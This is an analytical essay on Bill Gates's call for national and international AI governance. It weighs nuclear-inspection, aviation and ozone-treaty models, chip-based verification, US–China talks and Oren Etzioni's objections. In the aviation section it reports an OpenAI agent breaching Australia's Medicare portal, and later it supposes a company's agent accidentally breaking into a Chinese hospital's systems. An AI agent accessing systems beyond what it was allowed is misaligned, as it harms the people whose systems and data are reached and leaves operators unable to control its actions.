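The White House already has a Task Force for Super Intelligence, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged Clayton and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI*. An intelligence chief is well suited to lead on cyberattacks but not on issues such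 as schools and payroll taxes.

A small office with some say over other agencies' budgets might suit Gates's purpose better. Congress created one for cybersecurity, the Office of the National Cyber Director, in January 2021, and the Senate confirmed its first director that June. Recruiting would be harder for an AI office because most federal salaries are capped a little below $200,000, and AI companies pay their best researchers many times that.

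A central body would also make it easier for a president to favor some AI companies over others. Safety benchmarks are not very independent if the people who set them can lose their jobs for displeasing the president. Congress could reduce these risks by giving testing to a separate office that publishes its methods, and leaving the central body to settle disputes between departments.

### What the reorganization after 2001 cost

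Gates illustrates the size of the task with the US government's reorganization after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which he calls the largest since the Second World War. He notes that it aimed to improve only one function, national security, and he expects AI to demand much more.

Congress passed the law creating the Department of Homeland Security 14 months after the September 11 attacks. The department combined 22 agencies with about 180,000 employees. The Congressional Budget Office expected the reorganization itself to cost about $3 billion over five years.

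Making the new department work took far longer than creating it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the merger on its list of high-risk programs in 2003, and some of the department's management problems were still on the list in 2025. The Federal Emergency Management Agency lost much of its independence in the merger, and Congress restored some of its authority after the agency responded poorly to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Congress did not reorganize itself to match the new department. In 2004, the commission that investigated the attacks found that the department's leaders answered to 88 committees and subcommittees.

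Gates is asking for something closer to Clayton's post, director of national intelligence. Congress created that post in December 2004, more than three years after the attacks, to lead intelligence agencies that mostly stayed in their existing departments. This was much less disruptive than a merger, but the Pentagon kept control of a large part of the intelligence budget, and several directors have struggled to make agencies cooperate. An AI body without power over budgets would probably have the same trouble. Congress could create a small office within Gates's 100 days, but a new department would take years to work properly.

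### Nuclear inspections

Gates writes in the essay that even a country that organizes itself well "will still be exposed to risks that cross borders" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bill Gates calls for creation of global body*). He therefore wants an international organization that combines elements of nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the ozone treaties, but he does not say which elements.

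Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors visit the sites, measure the material and compare it with the country's records. Seals and cameras help them detect tampering between visits. They try to make sure no country has diverted 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount at which they can no longer rule out a bomb. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed that Iraq had hidden a weapons program, the agency sought wider rights to take samples and visit undeclared sites, and most countries have since granted them.

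An international AI organization would have countries declare their large data centers and training runs, and its international staff would check the declarations. Rival countries that would not believe each other's declarations might believe these inspectors.

But model weights, unlike plutonium, can be copied, and even those of a model as large as Kimi K3 fit on a drive the size of a phone. A thief who copied them would leave the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing. Inspectors can also measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, which tells them a lot about its possible uses, but they would have to run and test a model to learn whether it could help design a virus.

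The nuclear treaty also places its lightest obligations on the United States and China, the countries that would matter most for AI. Both are among the five nuclear powers it recognizes, and they accept inspections only voluntarily and at sites they choose. If the IAEA finds a violation elsewhere, it can report the country to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. Inspections and reports may not be enough to stop even a weaker country. Inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's plutonium figures in 1992, but North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

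### Aviation rules

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member countries, sets common standards for aircraft, pilots and airports. Each country writes the standards into its own law and enforces them through its own regulator. ICAO audits the regulators but cannot ground a plane. Pressure to comply comes from other countries. For example, if the US Federal Aviation Administration decides that a foreign regulator falls short, airlines from that country cannot add new routes to the United States.

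This is probably the most practical of the three models for AI. Countries would agree on tests for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, national regulators would run them, and international auditors would check the regulators' work without needing access to secret model weights. Governments made a small start in 2024, when the United States, Britain, the European Union and seven others formed a network of AI testing institutes, though China did not join.

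Aviation rules also require the country where a plane crashes to investigate in order to prevent another crash, and they allow the countries that registered and built the plane to take part. Australia's government did not learn that an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare portal until months later. A similar rule for AI would have given Australia a right to hear about the breach promptly.

Countries can enforce aviation standards because planes have to land in places where a government can enforce them. But an AI model can reach users over the internet from a country that ignores the rules, and an open-weight model, once downloaded, can run without any connection to its developer. Airlines also have their own reasons to avoid crashes, which kill their customers and destroy their planes, whereas the victims of a biological attack may never have used the model involved.

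ICAO usually takes about two years to adopt a new standard. AI models solved the UK's hardest cyber range about eight months after first completing its easier one. An AI organization would therefore need to update its tests faster than ICAO adopts standards. Its auditors could count a regulator's staff and completed tests, but a regulator might pass the audit while using tests that don't detect the danger.

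### The ozone treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set limits on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. Later amendments turned the limits into phase-outs. Rich countries largely stopped making CFCs by 1996, and poorer ones had until 2010. A fund paid for mostly by rich countries has spent more than $4 billion helping poorer ones switch to substitutes. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers, and every country eventually joined.

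Trade measures could be powerful for AI because few companies can make the most advanced chips, and an agreement could restrict sales to countries that joined. A fund could pay for poorer countries to test models, screen DNA orders and adapt AI to local languages, which would fit Gates's wish to spread the benefits. The Montreal Protocol also lets its members tighten existing limits without every country ratifying a new treaty. An AI agreement would need that flexibility because its thresholds would soon be out of date.

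But chemical companies could develop substitutes for CFCs, and no government thought it needed CFCs to remain a great power. Nobody has a substitute for advanced AI that is as good at fixing software but can't attack it.

Governments can measure CFCs in tonnes, and scientists can check the totals by sampling the air. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions fell after Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal production. A secret AI training run leaves no similar trace in the air for scientists in another country to measure.

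### What inspectors could learn from chips

Chips are the closest equivalent to plutonium for an AI inspector. Frontier training runs use at least tens of thousands of advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. A data center with 100,000 such chips draws well over 100 megawatts, about as much as a small city, so it is hard to hide.

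| Check | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers' sales records | Roughly how much computing power a country has | Smuggled chips, and chips from makers outside the agreement |
| Satellite images and electricity use | Where large data centers are and how big they are | What the computers are doing |
| Records kept by the chips themselves | Whether a training run matched what the developer declared | Chips without the feature, or with altered records |
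| Tests on a declared model | Many of the model's dangerous abilities | Models that nobody declared, and abilities that the tests fail to bring out |

Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, described a version of the third check in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and inspectors would compare the snapshots with the developer's account of the run. Nobody has yet used such a system to enforce an agreement between rival countries.

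Inspectors would have particular trouble with reinforcement learning. A model in this stage of training spends much of its time generating answers, as it does when it serves customers, so the two activities can look similar from outside. Limits on computing power also become less effective over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, in two years a developer could match today's model with one-eighth of the computing power, possibly too little for inspectors to notice.

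A limit on publishing model weights would be much easier to verify. Anyone can download published weights, so a foreign government could test the model to see whether it exceeded the agreed threshold. The two countries would still have to agree on the tests, and either could secretly share weights with an ally, but they could start without inspectors in each other's data centers.

### What the United States and China have agreed

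Gates told Reuters in August that China might restrict releases of dangerous models if the United States did so first. "The whole world would go along with that," he said. His staff were arranging a meeting with Xi Jinping at the time, tentatively for November, and Gates said Xi "might be surprised by how vehement I am".

In September, members of Congress called for talks with China. Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on how companies develop, test and use frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. House Democrats made a similar appeal, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*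 (2026) suggested that the two governments begin by defining urgent safety concerns and sharing research.

After Trump and Xi met that month, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel may be useful after an accident. If an American company's agent unintentionally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack. A quick call could prevent retaliation without either side having to reveal how its models work, but only if the company had noticed the accident and told its government.

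The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account said AI should remain "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement included this. Such an agreement would go further than an understanding in 2024, when the White House said Xi and President Biden had agreed on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

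So the two countries have a way to talk, but there are no published limits for either to follow. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments, but neither can inspect a company or enforce a rule. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai.

### Whether their interests align

China would follow an American example, as Gates expects, only if its leaders saw some benefit in doing so. They probably would in the case of biological weapons, because a contagious virus can spread to any country and neither government gains if a small group can make one. That makes Gates's plan to have countries monitor AI models that can design molecules a sensible place to start.

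Their interests overlap less on cyberattacks. Both want to protect their banks and power grids from criminals, but they also spy on each other through computer networks. The two governments might share warnings about criminal gangs while refusing any limit on their own hackers.

Open-weight models are harder still, because Chinese companies publish the best ones and win foreign users by doing so. If the United States restricted its own open models first, Chinese companies could take the remaining market, so China might then have more to lose by restricting its own. But the Chinese government has its own reasons to fear powerful tools that it can't monitor. It already makes companies register many public AI services, so it could enforce a limit if it wanted one.

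The United States and China disagree most about who should lead. An Associated Press report carried by PBS, *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), says in its headline that each sees the other as the problem. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) lists competition between their AI industries and differences in values among the obstacles. A July Brookings briefing, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), suggests the gap was growing shortly before the September talks. Gates's claim is therefore plausible for bioterrorism but doubtful for any rule that would make one country's lead over the other permanent.

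### Etzioni's case for existing regulators

Oren Etzioni would start with agencies that already have legal powers. In GeekWire, he points out that the Food and Drug Administration can rule on AI used in diagnosis and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue fraud. He also sees no need for a new agency to stop banks from using AI to refuse mortgages arbitrarily. He is right about mortgages, since federal law already requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, whatever software they use.

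Existing agencies also know their industries. A drug regulator understands why a wrong diagnosis is dangerous, and would probably write better rules for hospitals than a new AI office would.

But these agencies regulate particular uses of AI. None of Etzioni's examples covers a general model before anybody has chosen a use for it, and the bank regulator has no reason to check whether a model that assesses mortgages could also help someone grow a virus. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* treats existing powers and new cross-sector powers as options that Congress could combine. Etzioni is open to this too, since he wants to use current regulators while somebody works on the missing ones. In the abridged essay, Gates asks leaders to begin by identifying "where existing institutions are failing". He and Etzioni disagree mostly about whether using existing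 regulators or creating new ones deserves attention first.

Etzioni is more skeptical of a global body and calls the UN "the cautionary tale" for international bureaucracy. The Trump administration has gone further, with Kratsios telling the UN Security Council in 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. Under the aviation model, national regulators would keep the power to enforce the rules, which addresses part of this objection. Washington would be much less likely to accept a body with its own inspectors. However, Gizmodo's *Bill Gates Warns Humanity About AI* reports that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis have supported some form of global oversight.

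### "Years to build" and no time to wait

Gates writes that the framework "will take years" and that the world does "not have the luxury of moving slowly". Etzioni replies that Gates is "right twice, and that's the problem". If AI improves as fast as Gates expects, an organization that opens in 2030 could have rules designed for the models of 2027.

Gates told Reuters that the United States first has to establish which criteria would lead to which action. He called the argument over a self-regulating industry body "a silly conversation" and compared it to choosing a restaurant in which to discuss taxes. Applying the same reasoning to his top priority could save time. Governments could agree on a test for dangerous biological ability before they decide which organization will be responsible for it, and their existing testing offices could use the test immediately.

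The history of aviation is also somewhat encouraging. In December 1944, countries signed the convention that created ICAO, but it could not take effect until enough of them ratified it. They set up a provisional organization in 1945, which worked on standards until ICAO replaced it in 1947. Governments could also set up a provisional organization for AI, beginning with incident reports and shared tests and leaving inspections for later.

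In his letter, Gates asks for progress on cooperation with China by the time Trump hosts the G7 summit in 2027. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* describes a meeting between leaders and the heads of several AI companies at the 2026 summit in Évian, France. The G7 could agree on common tests, but China is not a member, so any joint commitment with China on biological weapons or open models would have to come from the separate US–China dialogue.
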